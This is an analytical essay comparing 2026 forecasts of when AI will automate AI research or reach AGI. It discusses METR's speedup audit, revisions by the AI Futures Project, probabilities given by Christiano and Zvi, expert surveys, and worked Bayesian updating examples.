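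The April revision mostly concerned METR's time horizon. Newer models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change is harder for outsiders to check, but both contributed to the headline date.

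In August the group added two more methods, one of which extended developers' revenue. It preferred the other, which extends "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, so

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which means May 2028. Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which Kokotajlo discounted. Changing only the starting uplift from 2 to 4 gives about 13 months, or September 2027, so discounting the survey made this estimate eight months later.

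He found it striking that all three methods gave him similar dates, and this made him somewhat more confident. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views. One person guessed the inputs to all three methods, so the methods' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

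#### What the group did with METR's estimate

The group took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would take much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, researchers would have to be nearly six times as productive to speed up progress that much.

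The group's August model had not anticipated this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Central date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
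| Extend the productivity gain per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date gets later if the forecasters also keep only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by just 1.2 times in May, because the speedup grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the runs they had kept before. Based on this and other evidence, every member of the team forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

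The first method in the table treats METR's estimate as exact. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 times, which would leave AI's own contribution far below 1.7. Taken literally, a 4% starting chance would also require evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 100 to reach 80%. A ratio of 5, like the one suggested earlier for METR's report, would raise it only to 17%.

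The 4% came from a model that could have been wrong, and nobody on the team would have bet at those odds. But if the model was wrong about the present, its surviving runs are an unreliable guide to 2027. The team looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion about where it was.

A cautious reader could combine the old forecast with the new one. Suppose the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 65% if METR is roughly right and 15% if it isn't, and the reader thinks METR is 60% likely to be roughly right. The combined chance is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 15%, or 45%. Zvi reached a similar figure by judgement, putting a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

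### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano's forecast drew more attention in November because of his reputation for caution. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers, and later ran safety work at the US government's AI standards centre. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself. He had also lost the bet with Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad, and says his most obvious forecasting mistake has been expecting progress to be slower than it was.

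Paul Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development continues without slowing, in an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026). He thought the risk of losing control of AI over the same year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions.

Christiano also gave numbers for other events, which are easy to confuse. In the lectures that alarmed Hinton, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would be in charge on Earth and people couldn't stop them. He compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. That 50% depends on how developers build AI, so it is not the chance of a takeover as things stand, or of superintelligence next year. Christiano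 (2026) adds in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that no quantitative model or set of similar past cases supports any such number, so each is a subjective opinion.

His opinion has changed quickly. In September, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. He had since changed his mind because of METR's report and AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had seen. He then asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning.

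Because of this second reason, his forecast does more than repeat METR's. But the step from mathematics to AI research is uncertain, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a new training method takes an expensive experiment. Christiano concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and that computing power limits it more. In his favour, developers are spending far more money and effort on automating AI research than anyone has spent on automating mathematics.

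His estimate of one in three is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for a similar milestone over about the same period. Both forecasts draw on METR's report, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone, but not twice as strong.

### Whether people should have moved sooner

Zvi largely agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought they came too late, since METR had only confirmed what insiders were already saying. He called its assessment "the null METR report", meaning the one people should have expected. The safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, yet Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi made only a small revision in November because he had already made the large ones.

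Probability theory supports part of his complaint. Before the result of an audit is known, the average of the forecasts one might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the forecast one holds now. Take the reader at 24%, and suppose the audit finds a large speedup in 60% of cases if a SAR is near and 20% if it isn't, which is the same ratio of 3. This reader should expect that finding about 30% of the time. The finding would raise the forecast to 49%, and its absence would lower it to 14%:

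0.30 × 49% + 0.70 × 14% ≈ 24%

Someone who was already 90% sure that METR would find a large speedup can raise their forecast much less, from 24% to at most 27% (24% ÷ 0.9). So a person can't consistently say both "I knew METR would find this" and "METR's report doubled my estimate".

The case for waiting is that an unverified claim deserved a discount. Until November, KSL notes, most of what the public knew about the technology and its risks came from the companies themselves. A company might usually claim a large speedup whether or not it had one, so the earlier illustration gave Anthropic's own claim a ratio of only 1.5. On this view, people who changed their forecasts in November had been right to hold back most of their belief until somebody independent looked. A forecaster who is surprised by a result they gave a 30% chance hasn't made a mistake.

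Both arguments seem right, but about different people. A reader who had given the audit's result a reasonable chance, and then changed their forecast, did nothing wrong. A forecaster whose model gave the result less than a 4% chance, when the company's staff were already reporting something similar, had discounted those reports too heavily. Kokotajlo's August estimate shows how this can happen. He set uplift at 2, rather than the 4 in Anthropic's survey, after also weighing a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. He then used a doubling time of 5 months, where the survey implied about 3.5, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. Each step was sensible, but both times he moved away from the survey partly because of Greenblatt's judgement.

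Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by writing down beforehand how they would respond to a result. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of this approach, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters imagined several evaluation results, such as AI matching top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and then estimated the chance that progress would speed up more than threefold. Eighteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but forecasters who record their answers this way can't later claim to have expected whatever happened.

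Forecasters who trust only measurements can also question which ones to include. Naam argued in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizon implied. He thinks benchmarks select for tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that their results don't carry over to ordinary research because it is too messy.

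Naam used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed, so he and METR could both be right if Anthropic is unusual. They could also both be right if AI is speeding up well-specified work while messy work lags. A forecaster should still include Naam's evidence. If his data are half as likely when a SAR is near as when it isn't, the probability in the worked example falls from 49% to 33%, which undoes nearly two-thirds of the audit's effect.

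### The panel, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey

The forecasts most often quoted against short timelines are older than METR's report and concern other milestones. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI academics in 2023, and their median forecast for machines doing every task was 2047. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the survey had 2,778 respondents, but it is a weak source that misstates the median as 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026, and its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

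The Metaculus forecast is the most recent of the three. TechBullion reports that in early 2026 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. On 26 July the median was October 2032. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general AI", which has a less demanding definition. Its median that day was August 2028, about four years earlier.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, offers a useful middle case. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

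| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2047 if before 2100 |
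| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano, quoted by Zvi | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About 33%, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | **35–65%**, without a slowdown |

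#### How much of the gap is real

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 are 23 years apart, partly because they use different definitions. A SAR only has to do AI research, while the panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every office job, and most of the panel has to agree that it does. The AI Futures Project thinks getting from AI research to every office job could take months. The panel might take a few more years to agree, so definitions probably account for two to five of the 23 years.

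Adoption delays could explain more of the difference between forecasts if the milestone depended on people using AI. Alexander calls the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them the "diffusion gap", and gives an even chance that it will exceed ten years. Adding ten years to his median of 2034 gives about 2044, close to the superforecasters' 2047. Medians don't add exactly, but this shows how someone could expect capable AI fairly soon and large effects much later.

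Timing explains a smaller part. Between August and November, Lifland moved his median for a SAR earlier by about three years, and Kokotajlo moved his earlier by one to two. If the panel's median had moved as much, it would now be between 2047 and 2049. The panel may move further when it is next surveyed, but the Metaculus forecast hardly moved in the first half of 2026, while the AI Futures Project moved its dates more than a year earlier.

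Both sets of dates would be later without their conditions, so the conditions partly offset each other. The panel gave a 20% chance that most members won't agree on AGI before 2100, so the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which happens after 2050.

That leaves a real disagreement of roughly 15 to 20 years. Most of it concerns whether faster AI research will keep speeding itself up, or slow down when it runs short of chips and meets tasks that are hard to grade. People also disagree about the effects. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about progress to 2030. Even if AI advanced rapidly, only industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year. Someone who accepted the AI Futures Project's date for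 a SAR could therefore still reject its picture of what would follow. The study also found large disagreements within each group, which a single median hides.

The faster forecasts have been more accurate recently, which is a reason to lean somewhat towards them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But forecasters who are equally accurate over a year can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so this isn't enough to dismiss the panel.

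A reader who can't decide between the two camps can give each a weight. Suppose the fast view implies a 70% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 and the slow view implies 5%. With a 40% weight on the fast view, the combined forecast is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5%, or 31%.

The weights should change as the dates pass. If the fast view has a weight of 40% and gives a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, while the slow view gives 2%, then the weight on the fast view should fall to 21% if 2027 ends without a SAR or a deliberate slowdown. This is because the chance of no SAR by then was 40% on the fast view and 98% on the slow view.
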